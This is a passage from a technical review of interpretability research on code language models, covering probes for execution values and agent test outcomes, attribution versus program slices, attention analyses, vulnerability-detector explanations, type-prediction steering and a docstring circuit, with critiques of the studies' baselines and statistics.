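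Another test used CRUXEval-O, in which models predict the outputs of short Python functions. At the position where the model gives its answer, probes recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance. The researchers had planned to analyse at least 40 errors per model, but the models made only 7 to 12. With ten errors, an observed probe accuracy of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 16 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. The test failed for all four models under the rule the researchers had set in advance, but it had too little data to show that the effect was absent.

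Better targets are hard to find in existing benchmarks because many outputs that don't appear in the prompt are empty lists, empty strings or Booleans, which are too easy for a probe to guess.

A positive control had a clearer result. Six models tracked a variable's value through Python programs whose text, according to Ravulapalli and Chadha, did not show the answer. When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the correct value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K baseline. This baseline is awkward because guessing only among visible values would always be wrong. A better baseline would be the accuracy of guessing from the values that such programs usually produce. Still, the control suggests that the probing procedure can find the correct value when a model represents it internally but answers wrongly.

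### A correct probe and a wrong answer

Such cases don't establish that the model held the value and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample in which the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final state R holds Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Z − 2, then picks the higher one, so it always picks 0.

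| Correct answer | State | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The model is wrong whenever Z is 1, but the probe is always right. The second logit is still −2 or −1 depending on the correct answer, so the information is lost only when the model picks the highest logit.

In general, if S stands for the logits, Ẑ for the model's answer and H for the remaining uncertainty about Z,

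H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ).

In the example, these quantities are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answer means comparing the first quantity with the third. To find out whether information was lost before the logits, a researcher has to train one decoder on the state and another on the logits.

The researchers tried this with Pythia-1.4B on a version of the noun-and-action task with six pairs. Of the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder for the state answered 14.0 per cent correctly and the decoder for the logits 18.1 per cent. They found no advantage for the state, but both figures are close to the present-set baseline of 16.7 per cent, and the decoders had only about 20 training examples per action, so the test could easily have missed a difference. The positive control on Python programs gave a similar result. The probe did not beat the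 model's own logits in any of the six models, and the value it recovered was the model's second choice in 29 to 41 per cent of cases.

### The model's later layers as a second readout

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare a probe with what the model itself can do with the same activation. They generated 24,300 short Python programs, 4,050 in each of six families, and ran each one to get its answer. The families cover passing a value along unchanged, arithmetic, branches, nested function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Every answer is a single digit, and every prompt ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so that the next token should be the answer. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, most closely.

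At every layer, they read the vector at the last position in two ways. A linear probe predicts the digit. The second readout, context-stripped decoding, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the vector after the chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the closing comment alone, without the code.
3. After the same layer, replace the vector at the last position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
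4. Subtract the logits the model gives for the comment when nothing is replaced, since the comment alone makes it favour the digit 1.

Chen and colleagues call an answer "available" from the first layer where the probe is right, and "ready" from the first layer where both readouts are right. In the main model, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, or 38 per cent of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of depth. If the gap is real, the layer where a probe first succeeds is weak evidence of when the model can use the answer.

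### How fair is the second readout?

The probe has some advantages in this comparison. Each probe trains on labelled programs from the same family, where the answers were not evenly distributed, so it can learn which digits are common. The second readout gets no training, and the subtraction removes the model's bias toward certain digits. This readout also counts only the highest score, but as the two-logit example shows, the full set of scores can identify the answer even when the top choice is wrong. Training a small decoder on the second readout's logits would make the comparison fairer.

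The definition of "ready" also lengthens the average gap. It requires the probe to be right too, so the gap cannot be negative, even when the second readout was right first. The probe was right no later than the second readout in 74.2 per cent of programs.

Removing the code can also make a usable vector fail, because in an ordinary run the later layers can attend to the program again. The team checked the method by keeping the original prompt and blocking attention from the question to the code after a given layer. The accuracy curves for the two methods had a correlation of 0.978. This suggests that moving the vector into a new prompt does little harm, but both methods cut off access to the code, so their agreement cannot show how much the later layers normally rely on it. The correlation also shows only that the two curves have a similar shape, and one could still be consistently lower.

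The readout misses some answers that the model gets right. In the main model, 8,255 programs never reached the "ready" stage, but the model still answered 1,460 of them correctly. Even after the last layer, the second readout gave the right digit for only 28.4 per cent of those 1,460. Chen and colleagues suggest that some correct answers depend on the original code, but that cannot explain the result after the last layer, where no attention remains and the saved vector produces the model's original logits. The disagreement must come from how the readout adjusts those logits, by subtracting the baseline and adding a category for all non-digit tokens. These cases make up only about 4 per cent of all programs, and the probe still tended to succeed first when the team left out the subtraction. The adjustment therefore affects the results for individual programs more than the overall tendency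 for the probe to succeed first.

A larger concern is that the answer is often visible in the program's code. In the family that passes a value along unchanged, the answer is there by design, and in branch programs it is often one of the digits after `return`. The study has no present-set baseline, so an answer that is "available" in an early layer may be a literal that the probe has learned to pick out. For one combination of model and task, probe accuracy averaged 72 per cent over the first 15 per cent of layers.

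A readout can also be correct at a single layer by luck. If two readouts produced independent random digits at each of 28 layers, both would be correct at the same layer at least once in about 25 per cent of programs. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. When the team required three correct layers in a row, about a quarter of the "ready" programs no longer qualified, but the average gap stayed at around 10 layers. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although a probe that always outputs a common digit would also pass the stricter rule.

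The best evidence that something changes at the "ready" layer comes from moving the vector into another prompt, `# The value of x is "`, with no subtraction and any token allowed as the answer. Vectors from earlier layers produced the right digit 3 to 18 per cent of the time, and those from the "ready" layer 20 to 44 per cent. This suggests that later layers can use vectors from the "ready" layer better than earlier ones. But the transfer still failed more often than it worked, so whether a vector is "ready" depends partly on the prompt, and the distance of 10.7 layers is specific to the two readouts used to measure it.

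### Predicting test results before the code exists

Test results are the execution labels closest to what programmers care about. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model's activations at the last prompt token, using 444 programming problems. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. The AUROC was 0.842 after the linear effects of prompt length were removed, and prompt length alone gave 0.657.

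At that point the model has not written any code, so the probe cannot be detecting a property of the program. It may be detecting how hard the problem is. The problems were labeled easy, medium or hard, and a classifier given only those labels would have been a natural comparison. Because the experiment used one attempt per problem, it cannot distinguish the problem's difficulty from the model's plan for that attempt.

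### Probing coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probe models that repeatedly edit a real codebase. They collected 22,714 runs of two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on the 1,231 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. In each task, an agent reads files, edits code and runs commands to fix a problem in a repository. The median run has 52 steps and two edits.

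After every edit, the researchers checked four properties of the code and labeled every token the model generated before the next edit with the results. They trained linear probes on five layers and put all runs of the same task in either the training or the test data. The table gives the AUROC of the best layer.

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
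|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.51. Silva and colleagues take this as confirmation that the signal is in the activations. The result shows that the probes were not merely fitting noise. But we cannot tell from shuffled labels, or from random labels for each occurrence of a variable, which cue a successful probe used.

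One such cue is test output, which stays in the context after an agent runs tests. A probe that detected a message about failing tests would do well on the real labels and score 0.50 on shuffled ones. The researchers could check for this by using only the steps between an edit and the next test run, or by training a classifier on the visible text alone.

A probe could also score well by tracking progress through the run. Before the first edit, no test can have started or stopped failing, so two of the four labels are always negative. The label for passing the benchmark's tests is negative too, because each task starts with a fault to fix. A classifier given only whether the agent had made an edit would therefore beat chance on all three. Jin and Rinard faced a similar problem with their probes for the robot on a grid, which could have relied on records of past operations. They tested for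 this by changing what the operations meant.

The results by layer also help to identify surface cues. When probes predicted whether code compiles on SWE-Bench-Pro, Laguna's first layer gave an AUROC of 0.76 and its best layer only 0.78. That benchmark covers several programming languages, so the probe may mostly detect the language, which would fit with its AUROC falling to about chance on SWE-Bench-Verified. When probes predicted whether code passes the tests, Qwen's AUROC on SWE-Bench-Verified rose from 0.65 in the first layer to 0.83 in the best, and the best layers lost only 0.05 to 0.09 when the probes were moved between benchmarks. Those probes must use more than the current token and its simplest context, although they could be detecting task difficulty or progress, which could also carry over between benchmarks. Campos and colleagues tested correctness probes under larger changes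 of data.

### Looking 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps later. For Laguna on SWE-Bench-Verified, the AUROC for predicting whether the tests would pass fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 over the first 25 steps, then levelled off at about 0.52. On SWE-Bench-Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65 over the same span, then levelled off at about 0.60. The researchers conclude that agents represent programs they have not yet written, with a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps.

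A simpler explanation is that the label often stays the same. With a median of two edits per run, many 25-step spans contain no edit, so a probe that reads the current state of the code will also predict the later state correctly. To show anticipation, the researchers would need to test the probes only where the property changes between the current step and the predicted one. The probes' level performance from 25 to 50 steps looks more like the effect of a stable feature of the task, such as its difficulty, than of a plan that fades with distance.

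### Separating the task from the run

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how far difficulty alone can go. An agent attempted two tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9. AUROC compares each failed run with each successful one, which makes 10 × 10 = 100 pairs:

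| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, although the predictor never looks at a run. Within either task, it is exactly 0.50. With many tasks, nearly all pairs come from different tasks. If w is the share of pairs from the same task,

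AUROC overall = w × AUROC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks.

For Laguna's runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, which Silva and colleagues collected with up to ten attempts per task, w is 0.00068. All of Laguna's attempts had the same outcome in 59 per cent of tasks, and all of Qwen's did in 65 per cent, so the outcome can often be predicted from the task alone.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the first ten steps of a run to predict whether it would succeed. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Shuffled labels also gave results near chance, so the probes passed that control even though they could barely distinguish successful runs from failed ones. For Laguna, three simple measures of run length predicted success better than the best probe across pooled tasks, but scored 0.50 within tasks.

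Other studies found the same pattern. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports that a difficulty score had an AUROC of 0.92 for coding agents, versus 0.62 to 0.63 for predictors that use data from the run. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, reconstructed a probe that predicts from the first few tokens whether a model will solve a math problem. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem.

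None of this refutes the finding that activations carry information about the current code. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from early steps, whereas the probes for current properties used whole runs. Their Laguna data also do not rule out a within-task AUROC as high as about 0.55. Later steps contain more information about the individual run, since features of the agent's visible behaviour predicted the outcome with a within-task AUROC of 0.656 once the run was complete. A direct test of the current-code probes would compare two attempts by the same model at the same task and step, after both had edited the code and before either had run a test.

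## Input attribution and attention compared with program dependence

Input attribution scores the tokens a model reads, so testing it requires a list of the parts of the code that matter. A backward slice provides this list for a given value. Statements outside the slice cannot affect the value, provided they don't crash or loop forever, so a model doesn't need them to work out the value correctly from the code. Slicing tools can produce these lists in bulk. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026), which trains models to write slices, uses such tools to get its correct answers for Java and Python.

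In `total`, the slice of the returned `s` leaves out lines 3 and 5, which set and update `n`. Suppose a model correctly answers 7 for `total([3, 9, 4], 5)`, and an attribution method gives the function's lines these invented scores:

| Line | Code | Score | In the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def total(xs, cap)` | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | `s = 0` | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | `n = 0` | 0.02 | No |
| 4 | `for x in xs` | 0.16 | Yes |
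| 5 | `n = n + 1` | 0.18 | No |
| 6 | `if x < cap` | 0.22 | Yes |
| 7 | `s = s + x` | 0.20 | Yes |
| 8 | `return s` | 0.08 | Yes |

If we call a line important when it scores at least 0.10, the method selects lines 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Four of these five are in the slice, a precision of 80 per cent. The slice contains six of the function's eight lines, so recall is 4/6, or 67 per cent, and lines picked at random would have an average precision of 75 per cent. A useful test needs functions with much more code outside the slice.

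A low score for a line in the slice is weak evidence against the method. The slice contains everything that can affect the value, and a model may barely need line 2 because it has learned that sums usually start at 0. The high score for line 5 is more suspicious. Either the method has produced a false positive or the model uses the line, and we cannot determine which from the slice.

### What the scores measure

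Let f be the logit for the answer, x the input vectors of all the tokens, and ∇ᵢf the gradient of f with respect to the vector xᵢ of token i. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give these formulas:

- gradient length = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖
- gradient times input = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ
- integrated gradients = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m

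The baseline b represents missing information and might be zeros or mask-token vectors. Gradient length measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the token. The other two estimate how much the actual token contributed to the output.

A function of one variable shows why averaging gradients is useful. Let f(x) = x up to x = 1 and f(x) = 1 after that, and let the input be 4. The gradient at 4 is 0, so the first two formulas give 0, even though replacing the input with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 4. The gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25 and the attribution is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

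An attention weight instead measures how much one head draws on a position at one point in the computation. The vector at that position may already contain information from other tokens, and later layers may not use what the head copied. A head could put most of its weight on `n` in line 5 without affecting the answer. Bastings and Filippova therefore recommend attribution over attention for finding which tokens mattered to a prediction, though they consider attention worth studying to understand the heads themselves.

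Attention weights also have no sign. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer changed in the direction the score implied. With attention, confidence sometimes rose, which means the removed input had been lowering it. Across nine datasets of text and images, raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods tested, and multiplying it by its gradient helped considerably.

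### When a model relies on text outside the slice

Suppose someone renames `n` to `result`. The slice of the returned value is unchanged, but a model that relies on variable names might answer 3, the final value of the renamed variable. A correct attribution would then give high scores to lines 3 and 5, and comparing it with the slice would mark both lines as errors. The main weakness of slices as an answer key is that they show what the program's result depends on, which may not be what the model uses.

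Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) show in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* that irrelevant text affects models. They altered Java programs without changing what the programs compute, then asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B whether statements about the results were true or false. The table gives its accuracy on programs from two benchmarks.

| Change to the program | HumanEval-X | CruxEval-X |
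|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Dead code added | 70.5% | 66.1% |
| Names replaced | 40.2% | 74.5% |

The added code has no effect on the result, yet it lowered the model's score on CruxEval-X by 17 points. An attribution method that highlighted this code could be describing the model correctly. The 40.2 per cent is harder to interpret, because guessing between true and false would score 50 per cent. Some of that drop may come from unusable answers, since the model's failed attempts contained malformed text more often than its successful ones.

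A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the model followed a name's suggestion, because unfamiliar code alone may cause errors. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) sets out a more specific test of whether misleading names move the output in the direction they suggest. In the example, an answer of 3 after the renaming would be much better evidence of this than an arbitrary wrong number.

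Rong and colleagues also used slices to change the model's attention, increasing the weight on tokens in the slice in about a quarter of the heads in some late layers. Their version of a slice keeps only code that depends on the input and affects the output, plus the conditions that control that code, so it would drop line 2 of `total`. Accuracy on the renamed HumanEval-X programs rose from 40.2 to 78.3 per cent, slightly above the score on the original programs.

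The gain suggests that the model does better when it draws more on the relevant code, but the intervention also shifted attention from the instructions to the code in general. Prompting the model to focus on the same tokens mostly worked less well. Steering towards randomly chosen code tokens would better test whether the slice itself matters.

### Planting a shortcut

One remedy is to make sure in advance that the model relies on a particular token. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with classifiers of English text:

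1. They took a dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added examples until it was 20 per cent larger. Each added example contained a special token that determined its label, whatever the text said.
2. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. They tested both on new examples that all contained the special token.
4. They ran each attribution method on the first model and checked whether the token came out on top.

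The third step establishes the ground truth. Models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7 per cent on these examples, and models trained without it scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict the label, so the models trained with the shortcut must have used the token.

The researchers also planted two harder shortcuts. In one, the special token counted only if a second token was present, and in the other the order of two tokens determined the label. Testing all three shortcuts on three datasets made nine tests for each model, and the table shows the lowest and highest precision across them. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, based on one top token for the simple shortcut and two for the others. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. LIME hides random sets of tokens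 and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT, but its precision was only about 0.5 on the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, as if it usually found one token and missed the other. The first two rows use the same gradients but score differently because averaging lets positive and negative components cancel. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros took more computation than gradient times input but scored the same.

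The checks are most convincing for the single-token shortcut. When two tokens together determine the label, the checks show that the model uses the pair, but not how a method should divide credit between the two tokens.

The same design would suit code. A researcher could add an unused statement such as `zq = 0` to some functions and let it determine the label that a classifier learns. Attributing the label to that statement would be correct, but scoring the attribution against a slice instead of the planted statement would count it as wrong, because the statement is outside the slice of every returned value. Bastings and colleagues tested only English, and their ranking of methods may not hold for code, since it already changed between two networks given the same text.

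### Attention compared with syntax and data flow

*What Do They Capture?* (2022) compared attention in code models with program structure more directly and reported that attention aligns strongly with the syntax tree. For each head, it calculated the share of attention weights above a threshold that connected tokens related in the tree. This share is a precision, so it does not account for relations the head misses.

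Anand and colleagues re-examined this kind of evidence. They averaged the attention weights of fragments that belong to the same code token, then turned each head's attention into a graph with an edge wherever the weight exceeded a threshold. They compared these edges with a graph of the program's syntax and another of its data flow, measuring recall as well as precision.

With a threshold of 0.3, precision was high but recall was very low. Recall was limited partly because the attention weights a head assigns from one position add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, however many relations the token has. With a threshold of 0.05, up to 19 weights can count. Anand and colleagues compared results across thresholds and used 0.05 for their main analysis.

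The choice of metric also changed which heads looked best. A token is almost always related in the syntax to the next token on its line, so a head that only looks at the next token has high precision. Take an invented program with ten lines of ten tokens and 600 syntactic relations:

| Head | Edges | Correct | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next token | 99 | 90 | 91% | 15% | 0.26 |
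| Looks more widely | 500 | 300 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |

The F-score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The first head has higher precision, though it may be responding only to position, and the second has a higher F-score. Anand and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The heads with the best precision often encoded only next-token attention, while those with the best F-scores covered more kinds of relation.

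They also use the attention maps as part of their evidence that code models encode relations among syntactic tokens and among identifiers, but not between the two groups. An example of a relation between the groups is the one between the `if` on line 6 of `total` and the names `x` and `cap`. Attention maps are weak evidence that a relation is not encoded, because information can reach a token through an intermediate one, as it did in the assignment programs of Wu and colleagues, without any single head linking the two ends directly.

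Zhao and Du plotted Pythia-1.4B's attention to such chains at three stages of training, using code such as `a = 42; b = a;` and sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo". In the sentences, attention linked each item to the one before it throughout training. In code, this pattern appeared later and was weaker. They attribute the difference to code's syntax and to the smaller amount of code in the training data, but the plots cannot separate these causes or show whether the model resolved the chains correctly.

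### Explanations of vulnerability detectors

There is less direct evidence about attribution on code than about probing. Rong and colleagues computed slices to steer attention, and the work on slicing used them as targets for a model to reproduce, but neither scored an attribution method against slices. The closest tests involve vulnerability detectors, which classify a function as safe or flawed. Researchers compare the code that an attribution method highlights with the statements thought to cause the flaw, generally without first establishing which statements the detector uses.

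Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, trained four detectors on each of four datasets of C and C++ functions. They used two answer keys. One listed every statement of a kind that can cause a flaw, such as a call to `strcpy`, an array access or a pointer dereference. The other, available for one dataset, was the path to the bug reported by a static analyser called Infer. If an answer key contained B tokens, they took the B tokens with the highest attribution and calculated

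alignment = tokens in both sets / tokens in either set.

The median alignment, averaged over four attribution tools, was between 10 and 20 per cent for the risky statements and at most 5 per cent for the paths. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude that the detectors aligned weakly with the statements and did not align with the paths.

These percentages need a random baseline. If the answer key covers a share p of the function's tokens, a random selection of the same number of tokens has an alignment of about p / (2 − p). That is 18 per cent if the risky statements make up 30 per cent of the tokens, and 5 per cent if the path makes up 10 per cent. The reported alignments could be better than chance, worse or no different, depending on these shares.

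The team then copied the risky statements to the front of the input. Average alignment rose by 36 to 111 per cent, and detection improved in 11 of 16 cases. But they counted the copied tokens as part of the answer key, which also raises the alignment expected by chance. In some cases, alignment rose while detection got worse.

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, used lines that the BigVul dataset marks as flawed. They added up the scores of the tokens on each line and rescaled the totals to give every line a relevance r between 0 and 1. With g equal to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for others, their measure is

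detection alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g),

summed over the lines of a function. Flawed functions that the detector misses count as 0. The table shows two detectors, each trained on two datasets and tested on BigVul.

| Detector | Training data | F-score for detection | Alignment, first-layer attention | Alignment, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | BigVul | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
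| CodeT5 | BigVul | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| LineVul | Devign | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| CodeT5 | Devign | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that even accurate detectors base most of their verdicts on lines that are not flawed. There is reason for caution about this conclusion, because the Devign-trained detectors (last two rows) had alignment as high as that of the accurate detectors despite detecting flaws poorly. About 5 per cent of the test functions are flawed, so flagging every function would give an F-score of about 0.10, and the Devign-trained detectors did little better. Alignment may therefore depend largely on something unrelated to detection, such as line length, since summing attention weights favours lines with more tokens. Running the same analysis on untrained networks would test this.

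The measure also penalises scores that are spread over many lines. In one function from the study, an unsafe `strcpy` on line 14 had a relevance of 0.354 and the other lines totalled 7.392, which gives an alignment of 0.354 / 8.392 = 0.04. Even if line 14 had received the maximum relevance of 1, the alignment would have been only 1 / 8.392 = 0.12. A method could therefore average 0.12 while often ranking the flawed line first. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), which evaluates detectors of vulnerable code changes, avoids this problem by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the first flawed line. That score would be 1 if line 14 came first, but it ignores the ranks of any other flawed lines.

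The marked lines are also an imperfect ground truth. The detectors read at most 510 tokens of code, and about 40 per cent of the flawed functions were longer, so some flawed lines may have been cut off. Marking a single line can also leave out relevant code. Whether a `strcpy` overflows depends on the size of the buffer, so a detector that analyses the code correctly should also use the line that allocates the buffer. A backward slice from the `strcpy` call would include that line.

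In the `strcpy` example, the detector's attention gave high relevance to a call to `memcpy` on line 18. Pintore and colleagues suspect a learned shortcut, because `memcpy` appears in 766 of 10,018 flawed functions in the Devign training data and `strcpy` in only 36. They do not report how often `memcpy` appears in safe functions, which would also affect whether a detector learned the association. One could test for the shortcut directly by replacing the `memcpy` call with equivalent code and leaving the `strcpy` flaw in place. If the detector then called the function safe, the attribution would have correctly identified what the detector relied on, even though the flaw was on a different line.

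## Interventions and circuit searches in pretrained code models

Replacing a `memcpy` call changes a model's input. Researchers can also keep the code the same and change the model's activations, which tests more directly whether the output depends on those activations.

### Repairing wrong type predictions

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, tested whether steering can correct a model's mistakes about types. The model reads a real program with one type annotation missing and has to supply it. In `total`, the missing annotation could be the `int` after `cap`. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase, which can fill a gap using the code before and after it.

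They started with Python and TypeScript files in which the model predicted the missing type correctly. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript with optional types. They then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations until the prediction failed, although none of these edits changes what the program does. In one 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's answer from `dict` to `Repository`.

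Each original program x⁺ and its edited version x⁻ form a pair. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between their activations,

t = average of [A(x⁺) − A(x⁻)],

where A is the residual stream at the last position before the answer. To stop common types from dominating, the researchers let each type be the answer in at most 25 examples per dataset. They then added the vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model read edited programs from other source files. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions that became right, with the steering vector before the slash and a random vector after it.

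| Edit | Python, 1B | TypeScript, 1B | Python, 7B | TypeScript, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Annotations removed | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Variables renamed | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| All three kinds | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

Random vectors repaired up to 31 per cent of the errors, probably because the researchers stopped editing each program as soon as the model's prediction failed. That leaves many programs close to the point where the answer changes, so almost any vector can change it back. Compared with this control, steering worked very well for renamed types and barely at all for renamed variables in TypeScript with the smaller model.

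Vectors from one language also repaired errors in the other. For renamed types, TypeScript vectors repaired 85 per cent of the Python errors, and Python vectors repaired 77 per cent of the TypeScript errors. Lucchetti and Guha call this nearly as effective as steering within a language, but that does not hold for every edit. With all three kinds of edit, Python vectors repaired 34 per cent of the TypeScript errors, compared with 51 per cent for TypeScript vectors. With renamed variables, Python vectors repaired only 20 per cent of the TypeScript errors, fewer than a random vector did.

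The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the steered model. This comparison covers only the kind of edit that steering repairs best.

### Whether steering shows that a model represents types

The same vector is used for every program, so it cannot contain the correct type for any particular one. If it makes the model write `dict` in one program and `int` in another, the difference must come from the model's processing of the code. The edited programs therefore still gave the model enough information to choose the right type.

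Lucchetti and Guha draw the stronger conclusion that the edits stop the model from recognising the task as type prediction, and that steering reactivates a type-prediction mechanism shared by both languages. Gorgone and Carcassi cite the result as a reason to probe for such a shared representation.

But a vector could repair the predictions without activating any such mechanism. Suppose that renaming types leads a model to prefer invented names such as `Type0`:

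| Edited program | Logit for the right type | Logit for `Type0` | Logit for `Type0` after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `int`, 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| B | `str`, 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A vector that lowers the score of every invented name by 1 repairs both programs. It would also work in both languages, since they share this kind of name. The right type was already the model's second choice, perhaps because of a surface cue. Listing the model's wrong answers before steering would show how often this explanation could apply.

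The position from which activations are taken also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared sources of steering vectors in three models and found that the best vectors come from states where a model is about to produce the desired behaviour. Lucchetti and Guha took their vectors from such a position, so the vectors may encode "write a familiar type here" rather than anything about a variable.

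Type steering clearly beat its random control, unlike the steering of variable roles, but it was not designed to predict a particular new answer. An interchange intervention would better test whether the type is an internal variable. A researcher could take the activation for a string variable, insert it into a program where the variable is an integer, and check whether the model now writes `str`. If the model uses this internal variable generally, the same swap should also change other code that depends on the type, such as which methods the model calls.

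### An early circuit for Python docstrings

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, searched for the components that a small model uses to document a function's arguments. The model has four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and its training data included English and Python. A prompt like theirs looks like this:

```
def connect(self, host, port, user, mode):
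    """open a connection
    :param host: machine name
    :param port: port number
    :param
```

If a docstring has just described the argument `port`, and `user` comes next in the function header, the model should predict `user`. A parser can confirm this answer from the order of the arguments, but it can't show how the model finds it. The model could look up `port` in the header and take the next name, count the lines, or rule out the names already documented. Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly sure that it uses both the lookup and the line count. To isolate the lookup, they added names to the header so that only the lookup gave the right answer, and accuracy fell from about 75 to 56 per cent.

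They then patched in activations from prompts with different names. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about `port` from its position in the header to the position of `user`. Head 1.4 also copies `port` from the docstring to the final `:param`. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use both pieces of information to attend to `user` and copy it. Because head 1.4 does two different jobs in one prompt, a single label for it would be wrong.

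In a final test, they kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from different prompts. This circuit was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the full model and 17 per cent for chance, so it kept 25 of the full model's 39 percentage points above chance. Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58 per cent. Removing two heads outside the circuit from the full model raised the model's accuracy to 72 per cent.

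The circuit is incomplete as ground truth, like the published GPT-2 circuit that omits the first MLP. Patching can also miss heads. Heimersheim and Janiak believe two of their eight heads are essential, although their main experiments could not detect them. Those experiments changed only the names in the prompt and kept the `:param` layout, so a head that tracks the layout had the same activation in both prompts.

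### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made circuits easier to find by training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

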